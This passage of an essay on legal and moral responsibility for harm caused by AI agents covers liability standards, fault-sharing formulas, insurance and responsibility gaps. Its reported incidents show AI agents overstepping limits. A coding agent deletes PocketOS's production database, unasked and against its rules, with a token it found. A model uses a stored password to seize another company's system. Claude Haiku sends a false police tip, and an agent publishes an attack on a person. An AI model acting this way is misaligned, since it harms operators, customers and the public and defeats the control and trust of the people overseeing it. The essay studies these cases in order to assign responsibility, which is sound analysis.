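Other wrongs besides hacking also depend on knowledge. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal work. One was a false tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The website marked it as spam. Anthropic called the overall impact of the incidents minimal, but suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026).

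A person who did this could be prosecuted, because in Pennsylvania it is an offence to pretend to give the police information about a crime while knowing that one has none. Nothing Anthropic has disclosed suggests that an employee knew of the tip when the model sent it, so the offence would be hard to apply to anyone. There is no obvious civil claim either, because the tip caused the police little loss. If it had named an innocent man and officers had arrested him, he would have suffered serious harm but would still have found it hard to identify anyone who meant to mislead the police. He might have had to sue for negligence, arguing that a company testing models on the live internet should have expected them to submit forms.

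### Judging the conduct from outside

One response is to hold the people and organisations behind an AI system to objective standards, which depend on conduct and risk rather than intention. The Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue for this in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). Because AI systems lack intentions in the human sense, they argue, a law that depends on intention could in effect give immunity to anyone who uses software in place of a person. In their view, no one should owe the public less care because they replaced a human agent with an artificial one.

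Courts already use such standards in two ways, which can lead to opposite outcomes in a case about an agent. A court can presume that someone intended the foreseeable results of their acts, or it can require reasonable care. Suppose the practice had tested its bookkeeping agent thoroughly, limited its access and told it never to guess passwords, but the agent guessed one anyway. If the court judged the agent's conduct as it would a clerk's, it would presume an intention to break in and could hold the practice liable. If it asked only whether the practice had taken reasonable care, the practice would win.

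The reasonable-care version is close to ordinary negligence, but it could still help victims if a legislature added it to a hacking statute that covers the cost of investigation and repair. Presuming intention helps victims more, but it makes agents more expensive to use, even for careful firms. Strict liability bills such as the draft CLAIM Act would reach a similar result more openly.

Hacking laws require intention partly because people often open the wrong page or keep using an old login by mistake. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court interpreted the federal statute narrowly, partly because a broader reading would have criminalized everyday computer use. An agent may open thousands of pages in a week, including some that their owners meant to keep private. An objective standard would therefore have to distinguish an obvious barrier, such as a password, from a page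 that someone forgot to hide. Such a standard is easier to defend for compensation than for prison sentences, because a criminal conviction, unlike an order to pay for damage, is a public judgement about a person's conduct. Whether anyone deserves blame without intent is a separate dispute.

### Inferring culpability from how the system was set up

Anirban Mukherjee and Hannah Hanwen Chang keep the idea of a culpable human but look for the evidence in the machine. Their paper *Operational Agency* proposes that courts examine three observable features of an AI system after it causes harm:

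1. The goals it pursued, as a stand-in for intent.
2. Its ability to predict results, as a stand-in for foresight.
3. Its safety measures, as a stand-in for the standard of care.

A court would then determine how developers, operators, users and those who adapted the model each contributed to these features, and divide responsibility accordingly. The AI itself would have no rights or duties.

An investigator looking into the guessed password would start with the instruction to obtain the invoice and ask whether anyone had told the agent to get it by any means. The log might show that the agent had recognised the password prompt as a barrier. The investigator would then check who had given the agent access to supplier portals and whether anything would have stopped repeated login attempts. If a partner had removed a limit on those attempts after complaints that the agent was too slow, that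 would be stronger evidence of the partner's state of mind than of the agent's.

This approach suits persistent agents because their settings and standing instructions leave a record. In the case of MJ Rathbun, a court would have had as evidence the agent's personality file, which included an instruction not to "stand down". But a feature of the system is only indirect evidence of what a person thought. An agent can pursue a goal that no one gave it, and a safeguard may be missing because of ignorance, lack of money or a considered decision to test without it. Judges would also assess the settings after the harm, when the danger seems more obvious than it did before.

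The method therefore works better as a guide to evidence than as a substitute for proving knowledge. In LASST's suit, the decision to test without the safeguards used in public products is relevant to what OpenAI's staff expected. That decision does not by itself amount to knowledge of the break-in, which LASST has to prove.

### A statute with separate tests

Legislators could settle the matter directly. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed an AI Agent Accountability Act, which would apply one test to the operators of agents and another to their developers.

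Separate tests for operators and developers make sense because the operator knows the agent's setting and the developer knows the model. Judging both by whether they knew of the particular break-in would nearly always clear the developer, while judging both by whether they knew the model's general tendencies would clear most operators, who have no means of studying those tendencies.

As in negligence, the legal test for developers shouldn't reward a company for not looking for problems. But if developers were liable for every tendency that reasonable testing would have found, the standard would again be close to negligence, and small developers would complain that they can't afford the testing a large laboratory can. Having separate legal tests for developers and operators would also lead to disputes over which applies, because a firm that adapts a model and then runs it has some of the knowledge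 of each role. OpenAI held both roles in the Hugging Face breach, so a law of this kind should let a victim use either legal test against the same company.

Like the other pending bills, this one will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first.

### The federal government's preference for liability

The Trump administration prefers existing liability law to new rules. That approach works for harms that negligence or product liability already covers, but it is much weaker for acts that are wrongful only if someone knew what was happening, a gap Weil pointed out.

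The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) offers a partial alternative. Bot Mutiny notes that in September 2026 the FTC confirmed it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices without proving that a company meant to harm or deceive anyone, so it could treat a false promise about testing much as Bonta does. Its powers are less suited to cases where the injured party was never a customer and received no promise, as with the Philadelphia police.

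## Dividing a loss among several responsible parties

A single act by an agent may result from mistakes by several parties, and more than one of them may be liable for it. Someone then has to decide how much of the loss each should bear, and who covers the share of any party that can't pay.

### The PocketOS incident

On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking and payment software, mainly for car rental firms. The database held the live records those firms relied on. The founder, Jer Crane, published an account the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, which came from Cursor and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when a credential failed to match. Without asking anyone, it decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage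 volume. It found an access token in an unrelated file and sent one command to Railway, the cloud provider.

The deletion took nine seconds and also erased the volume's backups. PocketOS's latest separate copy was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, but the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild the records from payment histories, calendars and emails.

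| Party | Part in the loss | Public response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, the model developer | Its model chose to delete data instead of asking | None in the first days |
| Cursor, the agent builder | Its agent ran the command despite written rules against destructive steps that nobody had requested | None in the first days |
| Railway, the cloud provider | Its programming interface (API) deleted data at once, and its token screen didn't make clear how much access a token gave | Acknowledged both, recovered the data and added a 48-hour delay |
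| PocketOS, the operator | It kept a powerful token where the agent could read it and had no recent separate backup | Blamed Cursor and Railway, and said it hadn't known what the token could do |

Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He and Crane quote the same command, so they agree on what the agent did, but they disagree about the token. Crane had made it to manage web domains, and he says every Railway token gives full access. Abdelwahab replies that customers can limit a token to one project or environment. He doesn't describe a way to limit which operations it can perform, so a narrower token might still have allowed the deletion.

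The size of the loss is also uncertain. Abdelwahab says PocketOS has all its data back, while The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup’s Entire Database in 9 Seconds* reports that a three-month gap in the data remains. If Abdelwahab is right, the loss is mainly a weekend's disruption and the cost of sorting out the accounts. Crane has consulted lawyers, but no court appears to have ruled on the incident.

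### How courts set the shares

The AI Incident Database lists PocketOS as both the agent's deployer and one of the parties the agent harmed. Under an older rule, a claimant who was partly at fault recovered nothing. Most courts now use comparative fault, where a judge or jury assigns each party a percentage of the fault and reduces the claimant's damages by the claimant's own share. If PocketOS had lost $40,000 and a jury found it 30% at fault, it could recover at most $28,000 from the others.

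Many American states keep part of the old rule. In Texas, a claimant who is more than 50% responsible gets nothing, so one percentage point can decide the case. Cursor's users now have to sue in Texas courts instead of going to arbitration, under a change to its terms that ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) dates to August. This percentage rule applies to negligence claims, and breach of contract claims may follow different rules.

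Courts generally divide a loss by considering how careless each party was and how much its conduct contributed to the harm, but they have no formula for turning these factors into percentages. English judges must reach a result that is "just and equitable". In *Jackson v Murray* (2015), a car hit a 13-year-old girl who had stepped out from behind a school minibus in Scotland. The trial judge put her share of the responsibility at 90%, the appeal court at 70% and the UK Supreme Court at 50%, all on essentially the same facts.

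In a case like PocketOS's, a jury might fault Railway because its dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours while its API did not, which suggests Railway knew accidental deletions were a risk. The jury might also fault PocketOS because, as Crane concedes, Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups.

A party's share of a loss can be larger if it knew of the risk, and the risk of agents misusing credentials is becoming better known. *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) describes a test in which an early Anthropic model found a stored password and used it to take control of another company's system. Operators now have less excuse for leaving credentials within an agent's reach.

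### Two formal measures

Researchers have tried to make such judgements more exact. Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a measure in 2004 that builds on an ordinary legal test, whether the harm would have happened but for what this party did. That test gives a strange answer for an 11–0 vote. Changing any one vote leaves a 10–1 majority, so no voter made a difference and nobody seems responsible. Chockler and Halpern therefore count the other votes that would have to change before this one became decisive. If k is the smallest such number, then

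responsibility = 1/(1 + k)

In the 11–0 vote, five other voters would have to switch sides to make it 6–5, so k = 5 and each voter's responsibility is 1/6. In a 6–5 vote, each of the six majority voters is already decisive, so k = 0 and each one's responsibility is 1.

PocketOS's loss resembles the 6–5 vote. It could have been avoided if the model had asked first, if Cursor's software had blocked the command, if Railway had delayed the deletion, or if PocketOS had kept the token away from the agent. All four parties therefore score 1, and none can escape responsibility by pointing to the other three. But the scores don't determine each party's share of the loss. Scaling them to add up to 100% would give each party 25%, however careless or careful it had been. Chockler and Halpern account for what people knew in a separate measure called blame, which averages a person's responsibility over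 the situations that the person thought possible.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation, does produce shares that add up to the whole. It imagines the parties arriving one at a time, records how much each adds to the total on arrival, and averages the results over every possible order:

share of party i = average over all orders of [v(S with i) − v(S)]

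Here S is the group that arrived before party i, and v is the expected loss if only the members of a group had made their mistakes.

Suppose all three firms behind the bookkeeping agent's $100,000 payment made a mistake. The practice let large payments go out unchecked. The builder's memory software didn't compare condensed account numbers with the originals. The developer knew that its model sometimes swapped digits and warned nobody. Experts estimate that no single mistake would have caused a loss, and that the builder's and developer's mistakes together would have caused none if the practice had checked the payment. They put the expected loss at $60,000 from the practice's and builder's mistakes together, $40,000 from the practice's and developer's, and $100,000 from all three.

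| Order of arrival | Practice adds | Builder adds | Developer adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice, builder, developer | $0 | $60,000 | $40,000 |
| Practice, developer, builder | $0 | $60,000 | $40,000 |
| Builder, practice, developer | $60,000 | $0 | $40,000 |
| Builder, developer, practice | $100,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Developer, practice, builder | $40,000 | $60,000 | $0 |
| Developer, builder, practice | $100,000 | $0 | $0 |
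| **Average** | **$50,000** | **$30,000** | **$20,000** |

The practice gets the largest share because no loss happens without it.

The calculation depends on estimates of what the loss would have been if only some of the parties had made mistakes. If the experts put the loss from the practice's and builder's mistakes alone at $80,000 instead of $60,000, the developer's share falls by a third, to about $13,300. The result also depends on who counts as a party. When every mistake is necessary for the loss, three firms owe a third each, but if the developer were two companies counted separately, together they would owe half. The Shapley value also measures contribution to the loss rather than carelessness, so a developer that had taken every reasonable precaution would still get a share if its model had played a part. A court would therefore first have to decide who was at fault. The method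 is more useful for making experts state their assumptions than for replacing the jury's judgement.

### When one party can't pay

Suppose a court holds all three firms liable and sets the shares at 50%, 30% and 20%, but the practice has only $10,000. How much the client recovers then depends on a separate rule. Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the client can collect the whole loss from any of them, and a defendant that pays more than its share can then seek reimbursement from the others.

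| | Practice pays | Builder pays | Developer pays | Client recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate shares | $10,000 | $30,000 | $20,000 | $60,000 |
| Joint and several liability | $10,000 | $54,000 | $36,000 | $100,000 |

With separate shares, the client bears the $40,000 that the practice can't pay. With joint and several liability, the builder and developer cover the remaining $90,000 in proportion to their fault, three to two. The client could collect the full $90,000 from the developer alone. The developer would then have to recover the builder's $54,000 share, and would bear that share too if the builder had gone out of business.

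The usual objection to joint and several liability is that a rich defendant can end up paying for almost everything. In *Walt Disney World v. Wood* (1987), a woman was injured on a Florida go-kart ride when her fiancé drove into her. The jury found her 14% at fault, him 85% and Disney 1%, and Disney had to pay 86% of the damages. Florida has since largely abolished the rule. Other states keep it only for defendants above a certain share of responsibility. In Texas, that share is generally 50%, so the rule would not apply to any of the bookkeeping firms and the client would get $60,000. The European Union's new product liability rules make manufacturers jointly and severally liable for the harm those rules cover.

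A large model developer could easily end up in Disney's position, since it is often the only party with much money. Even so, joint liability seems fair when the victim had no dealings with any of the firms. The builder chose its model developer and its customers and could have asked whether they were insured, but someone like Shambaugh had no such chance. The bookkeeping client falls in between, because it chose the practice and could have checked its finances but had no say in which creators the practice used.

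### How contracts move the loss

The companies behind an agent can agree in advance who will bear a loss. A disclaimer removes a kind of liability, a cap limits the amount owed, and an indemnity requires one party to cover another's costs.

Agent companies' terms mostly push losses towards the customer. Under Cursor's *Terms of Service*, a user who lets the agent run code without manual review is "assuming all risks associated with the execution of automatically generated code". Cursor's *Master Services Agreement* excludes all liability for features still in testing. ConductAtlas' *Provision record* quotes a clause in which customers agree to "indemnify and hold harmless" Anthropic, and another warning that the agent's actions may not "operate as you intended". Cloud providers are revising their terms too. Vercel's *updates to legal terms* explains a change meant to clarify who is responsible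 when an AI tool acts on a customer's account, including a tool from another company that the customer has connected.

Suppose the bookkeeping agent costs $500 a month and the builder's contract caps its liability at a year's fees. If the practice somehow paid the client the full $100,000, it could recover at most $6,000 of the builder's $30,000 share. An indemnity would shift more of the loss to the practice. If the practice had promised to cover claims against the builder, the builder could pay the client $30,000 and demand it back, leaving the practice responsible for $80,000. But the practice has only $10,000, so the builder would still bear most of its share.

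None of this binds the client, because two companies can't sign away the rights of someone outside their contract. PocketOS's acceptance of Cursor's terms likewise doesn't bind the car rental firms. The firms may still recover little from Cursor or Railway, because their loss is mostly financial and negligence law limits recovery for that kind of loss.

Courts also refuse to enforce some terms between the parties themselves. In the UK, a business can't exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, and many other exclusions must be reasonable. The European Union's product liability rules don't let a manufacturer use a contract to limit its liability to an injured person. Anthropic has warned investors that its liability caps may not be "enforceable or adequate" for claims over autonomous agents, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable'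 Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*.

Large customers can sometimes negotiate for the AI company to indemnify them. Sellers (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic's filing disclosed indemnities with no cap.

### Insurance

If the practice's insurance paid its full $50,000 share, the client would recover everything under either rule. But some insurers are withdrawing from this risk. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. The broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. A narrower one excludes only personal and advertising injury. Either clause could leave a business uninsured if its agent published an attack like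 MJ Rathbun's.

General liability policies wouldn't normally cover the bookkeeping client's loss anyway, since it is purely financial, so the practice would turn to its professional liability policy. W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, has drafted a much wider exclusion for such policies that applies to almost any use of AI. Many older policies don't mention AI, which may help the practice but leaves the insurer covering a risk it didn't account for in the premium.

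Other companies sell policies written for AI. Armilla, which began offering cover through insurers at Lloyd's of London in 2025, tests a system first and pays for certain losses if the system later performs worse than expected. This cover is better suited to gradual drift in an agent's behaviour as its memory grows than to a single error such as a garbled number, because an agent can send $100,000 to the wrong account while its overall accuracy stays the same. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company links insurance for agents to a standard called AIUC-1. To get a certificate, a company must pass an outside audit of its safeguards, and its agent must pass technical tests for problems such as data leaks and unsafe tool use. The tests are repeated while the certificate lasts.

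Insurers can also make cover depend on payment limits, human approval for large sums, restricted credentials or complete logs. Such conditions could do a lot to prevent accidents, since an insurer sees claims from many firms and can learn which precautions work. But they are a risk for customers. If the practice told its insurer that a person approved every payment above $10,000, but the agent's credential allowed $120,000, the insurer might refuse to pay.

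The hardest risk to insure is a fault in a model that thousands of agents share. Insurers can cover car accidents because they rarely happen all at once, but one bad update could cause every customer a loss on the same day. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that a catastrophe could exceed insurers' expertise as well as their capacity. Insurance already falls short for smaller losses. Sellers reports that Anthropic's insurance didn't fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

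### The judgment-proof problem

A firm with few assets may also take too little care to prevent harm. In 1986 the economist Steven Shavell analysed this as the judgment-proof problem, which arises when people can cause more harm than they can pay for.

Suppose the practice faces a 5% chance each year of a $100,000 loss and could remove the risk by spending $2,000 on checks. The expected loss is $5,000, so the checks are worth buying. But a practice with only $10,000 can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is $500. If it considers only money, it will skip the checks. It also has little reason to buy insurance, because a policy covering the whole loss would cost at least $5,000 a year. Raising its share of the liability from 50% to 100% would change nothing, since it couldn't pay even the $50,000 it would owe at 50%.

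The problem is likely to grow as agents let very small firms do the work of large ones. A person working alone could run a hundred bookkeeping agents with no more savings than before to cover a loss. Lawmakers could require insurance, minimum assets or a deposit for each agent. Compulsory insurance works only if insurers are willing to sell it. They must also charge careless firms more, because otherwise insured firms have even less reason to be careful.

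Another response is to hold a better-funded party liable as well, which joint and several liability does indirectly. A builder that knows it may have to pay for its customers' mistakes has a reason to require insurance or to design an agent that holds large payments until someone approves them.

### Charging whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should often place a loss on whoever could have avoided it at the lowest cost. That party then has a reason to prevent such losses, and society spends less on accidents and precautions combined.

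In the PocketOS incident, there is a strong case that Railway could have prevented the loss most easily. It had already built a 48-hour delay for its dashboard, and extending the delay to the API took less than a week and protected every customer. Making a model that never misjudges a command would be far harder. But PocketOS could also have kept a recent copy of its data elsewhere for fairly little money, and a separate copy protects against many other accidents. Charging Railway for the whole loss would weaken PocketOS's incentive to keep such a copy, which is one reason to divide the loss by percentage instead.

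For the bookkeeping agent, the cheapest precaution depends on what caused the loss. The builder's automatic comparison of account numbers would cost $200,000 a year across 10,000 firms, or $20 each. Each call to the supplier costs the practice $10. For garbled numbers, the builder's check would therefore be cheaper for a firm that makes more than two large payments a year. The call also catches an employee's typing error and a fraudster's false invoice, which the builder's check would miss because the original number is already wrong.

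Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, instead bases responsibility on who could have refused. Under his "Downstream Principle", whoever accepts an output and acts on it is responsible for doing so. The agent builder doesn't have to carry out what the model suggests, and a tool provider doesn't have to grant every request. The agent's owner has the final responsibility for using the system at all. In the PocketOS case, this principle would put some responsibility on Railway for allowing the deletion, and the ultimate responsibility on PocketOS. Burgess gives no way to calculate each party's percentage and expects most complicated cases to end in a compromise among several parties.

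His principle rightly rules out the excuse that the agent was acting on a model's instructions. The principle is less convincing when applied to owners, because someone free to refuse a service may still be unable to see its dangers. Crane could have declined to store the token, but says Railway never told him what the token could do. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, raised the same difficulty in September. According to Free Press Journal, he expected liability to fall on the developers or users who instruct an agent, but asked whether an innocent user should be liable for a result that nobody foresaw.

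Calabresi's test would excuse that user if the developer or builder could have prevented the result more cheaply. But the test works poorly as the only rule, because the victim may have to pay experts to compare precautions before collecting anything. Under joint and several liability, the firms could make that comparison later, when they divide the damages among themselves. They have the logs and know what each safeguard would have cost.

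## Whether anyone is to blame: the dispute over responsibility gaps

The law can make a firm pay for the bookkeeping client's loss without finding that anyone there behaved badly, but blame is a harsher judgement. Some philosophers argue that machines that learn and act on their own will cause harms that seem to call for blame even though nobody deserves it. They call this a responsibility gap.

### The argument for a gap

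The term comes from Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). Matthias assumes that people deserve blame for an act only if they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose to act differently. Ordinary machines fit this rule well because the manufacturer specifies how the machine will behave, and an operator who switches it on accepts responsibility for that behaviour. If the machine departs from the specification, the manufacturer is responsible.

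Machines that learn can behave in ways their manufacturers couldn't have predicted. In one of Matthias's examples, an office lift that adjusts itself to the traffic in its building leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this because the lift had changed its own settings since installation. Better engineering wouldn't have removed the problem, since a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. Software agents also act out of their creator's sight, so a creator may hear of a fault only much later.

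Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies similar reasoning to war. In his example, an aircraft controlled by an AI bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The AI has a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, and hasn't mistaken them for fighters. A human who did this would face a war crimes charge, but Sparrow argues that nobody could fairly be tried here. The programmers built the aircraft to make choices they couldn't predict, and blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. The commanding officer didn't choose the target. The machine can't be punished, because punishment has to make the one punished suffer. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be wrong, since a just war requires that someone can answer for each death.

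Put together, the argument runs:

1. People deserve blame for an act only if they had enough control over it and knew enough about it.
2. The makers and operators of a learning machine lack that control and knowledge for some of its acts.
3. The machine can't deserve blame either.
4. So for some harmful acts, nobody deserves blame.

### Risks that people chose to take

The weakest step is the claim about makers and operators. They may have had no control over the particular act, but people often deserve blame for things they couldn't control at the time. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives the example of a drunk driver who is in no state to avoid a crash. The driver is still responsible for choosing to drink while knowing that a drive home would follow. Similarly, someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is responsible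 for the outcome. Even Matthias accepts in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without proper warnings.

If the account given by MJ Rathbun's operator is true, the operator neither ordered the attack on Shambaugh nor read it. But the operator ran an agent with a combative personality file, told it to answer comments without asking, and let it publish unread posts. The operator deserves some blame for those choices, even though the agent chose the words.

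People may even want this distance. In experiments that Nils Köbis and colleagues published in 2025, participants earned more money for reporting higher die rolls. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they set a program's goal somewhere between accuracy and profit, fewer than one in five chose full honesty. The experiments measured cheating, not blame, but they suggest that people can use a vague instruction to get a dishonest result without asking for it.

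Sparrow anticipates this objection. An artillery officer knows that some shells will land off target, accepts that risk by firing, and is responsible for the people they kill. Sparrow agrees that the comparison may work if a weapon's autonomy only makes it hard to predict. He thinks it fails if the weapon really chooses its own targets, because the officer would then be held responsible for a decision the weapon made.

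With that concession, the argument no longer covers many ordinary accidents. When the bookkeeping software turns 4471 into 4417, it hasn't adopted a purpose of its own, so the practice is in much the same position as the artillery officer.

But people who accept a risk don't always deserve blame. A practice that tests its agent, limits its access and checks large payments may still lose $900 to a stranger, though nobody has done anything wrong. Fault can also be much smaller than the harm. If a tired engineer skips one test and an agent's mistake then kills a patient, the engineer deserves some blame, but perhaps much less than seems fitting for a death. The same mismatch occurs without machines, since a driver who looks away for a second may kill a child or hit nothing.

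Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever a military robot does, even without a causal link to its acts. They call this "blank check" responsibility. It would give victims someone to question, and it might make that person more careful about allowing the robot's use. But a promise to take the blame doesn't make someone culpable. Punishing a general who made that promise but took every reasonable precaution would still be unfair.

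### Blaming the machine or the company

Another way to avoid a gap is to say that the machine itself can be responsible. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List compares AI systems with companies. Both can be what philosophers call intentional agents, which have something like beliefs, something like goals, and the ability to act on them. We explain what a company does by its aims, and List argues that this is a good, if provisional, reason to think it has them. The bookkeeping agent arguably qualifies too, since its notes represent suppliers and accounts, and it acts to get bills paid.

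In earlier work on companies, List and Philip Pettit argued that a group can be held responsible only if it faces a morally significant choice, can judge the options, and controls which one it takes. List thinks that AI systems might one day meet such conditions. He would allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if designers have made them capable of moral agency or someone has agreed to take over the liability. Da Silva (2022), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence and liability*, replies that demanding "moral" AI is too onerous when there are other ways to check a system's quality. Da Silva also argues that a transfer of liability can fill a gap only if independent rules already justify holding the group responsible.

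Sparrow objects that a machine can't suffer. We could cut its pay, lock it up or destroy it, but none of this would be punishment unless the machine suffered in a way that moved us. We would also have to feel that we had wronged it if we later found it innocent. Courts convict companies, which can't suffer either, but a conviction affects managers and shareholders, who can explain what happened, feel ashamed and change how the company works. The agent MJ Rathbun published an apology but left its attack online. Nobody could tell whether the apology meant anything, or whether the agent would repeat the attack after its operator switched models.

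*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* argues that Sparrow's position is incoherent because it treats a machine as making genuine decisions for which it isn't responsible. Sparrow's best answer is to compare the machine to a child soldier, who makes real choices but doesn't understand their moral side fully enough to be responsible in the way an adult would be. The comparison shows that someone can make real decisions without being fully responsible for them, but not that nobody is to blame, since most people strongly condemn a commander who gives a child a gun. Sparrow could reply that the commander is guilty of sending the child and not of the particular killing. That distinction is fair, but a victim's family would be unlikely to say that no one was to blame.

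At the firm that built the bookkeeping agent, several people may each have made a small mistake. A designer may have assumed that testers would check condensed notes, the testers may have assumed that customers would, and a manager may have approved a short test. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, argues that an organised group can bear responsibility beyond that of its members, which would let us blame the firm for having no procedure that caught the problem. The view is easier to defend for firms than for AI systems, because a firm contains people who can understand the criticism.

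### What is missing when nobody is to blame

Some philosophers deny that there is a gap. Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer say that a gap exists only if it seems fitting to hold people to account but nobody is a fitting target, or nobody is to the right degree. They think our everyday ideas about responsibility can usually handle new technology. Either somebody took an unjustified risk and deserves blame, or nobody did and the harm was an accident. Matthias himself reaches the second result in an example about a remote-controlled vehicle on Mars. The technician loses it in a hole because of a sandstorm and a long radio delay, and Matthias says that nobody is responsible and society bears the cost. A lift that makes an unavoidable error seems no more puzzling. Matthias can say that such cases will become more common, but that is mainly an argument for insurance and better safety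 rules.

Daniel Tigard also rejects the gap, for a different reason. He regards responsibility as a flexible set of practices, which includes demanding explanations, correcting behaviour and withdrawing trust. People can do some of this with a machine, for instance by restricting it. This is useful advice about what to do after an accident, but it doesn't show that anyone is to blame. We also repair or switch off a faulty boiler without holding it responsible.

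Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci take a middle position and divide the problem into four gaps. The examples in the table apply their categories to the bookkeeping agent.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | Every firm took reasonable care, and the agent still paid the wrong account |
| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain the act to the people it affected | The practice can't tell its client why the agent used that number |
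| Public accountability | An official who can explain a decision to citizens | A tax office runs a similar agent and can't say why it refused a refund |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duties and can carry them out before harm occurs | The practice and the builder each think the other checks account numbers |

The division is helpful because the gaps need different remedies. Complete logs can help with both kinds of accountability, and clear duties and training can help with active responsibility. These remedies will not and should not make anyone culpable if everyone was careful.

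When something terrible happens, people may still want someone to be punished even if no one is to blame, and compensation doesn't meet that wish. John Danaher calls this a "retribution gap" and worries that the public may look for scapegoats. The strength of people's anger isn't evidence that anyone deserves it. In surveys that Gabriel Lima and colleagues published in 2021, people wanted to punish automated systems for harm, although they doubted that this would deter anything or achieve retribution. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* discusses the related objection that military robots would leave no appropriate subject of punishment.

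Danaher has also argued that some responsibility gaps are welcome. Suppose a hospital has one organ and two patients who will die without it. Whoever chooses may feel guilty for years, even if the choice was reasonable, and leaving the choice to a machine could spare a doctor that burden. The argument works only for tragic choices, so it doesn't excuse a firm that would prefer not to answer for its agent. Even in the hospital, someone has to choose the machine's criteria and defend them.

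### The moral crumple zone

People can also make the opposite mistake and blame someone who had little control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this person to the front end of a car, which collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. When an automated system fails, the nearest human takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

Her main aviation case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected and the flight computer stopped preventing stalls. One pilot raised the nose, which is the wrong response to a stall. Another tried to lower it, but the controls gave neither pilot any sign of what the other was doing. The nose then rose so far that the computer rejected its readings and the stall warning stopped. Each time a pilot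 correctly lowered the nose, the warning came back. The aircraft hit the water 4 minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze.

French investigators described several causes, including poor training and the feedback the pilots received from the aircraft. American news reports focused on the pilots. CNN mentioned only in the second half of its story that Airbus had known about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors, though not yet on this aircraft.

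Elish traces the pattern to regulation as well as the press. American rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flight the autopilot handles. Under the certification standards, an autopilot has worked correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, so if the handover then goes wrong, only the pilot can have failed. But research has found that automation reduces pilots' awareness and weakens their manual skills, so they are least prepared when they have to take over.

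In May 2026 a French appeals court reached nearly the opposite verdict on the crash, convicting Airbus and Air France of manslaughter and holding them "solely and entirely responsible" (AFP, *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash*, 2026). A lower court had acquitted both companies in 2023 because it found imprudent errors but no indisputable causal link with the crash (Claims Journal, *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash*, 2026). Prosecutors blamed poor training and a failure to follow up earlier sensor faults. The president of the victims' association said the dead pilots had been "rehabilitated" (Insurance Journal, *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash*, 2026). Both companies said they would appeal.

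The verdict shows that blame can shift from the operators to the organisations, but it took 17 years. "Solely" may also be an overstatement. Elish herself writes that the pilots should have had enough knowledge and time to recover from the stall. People with limited control can still deserve some of the blame.

In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software misidentified her, and Uber's system had disabled the car's built-in automatic braking. The day after the crash, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. The driver had apparently been streaming a television show and deserved some of the blame. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation. Prosecutors never charged Uber.

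Elish expects operators to become crumple zones, and so take the blame, mainly after sudden, well-publicised accidents. She contrasts these with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer rather than the technicians, who had no way to see the fault, and investigators had spent months on it before the story became public. Her evidence is a handful of cases, so it can't show how common crumple zones are.

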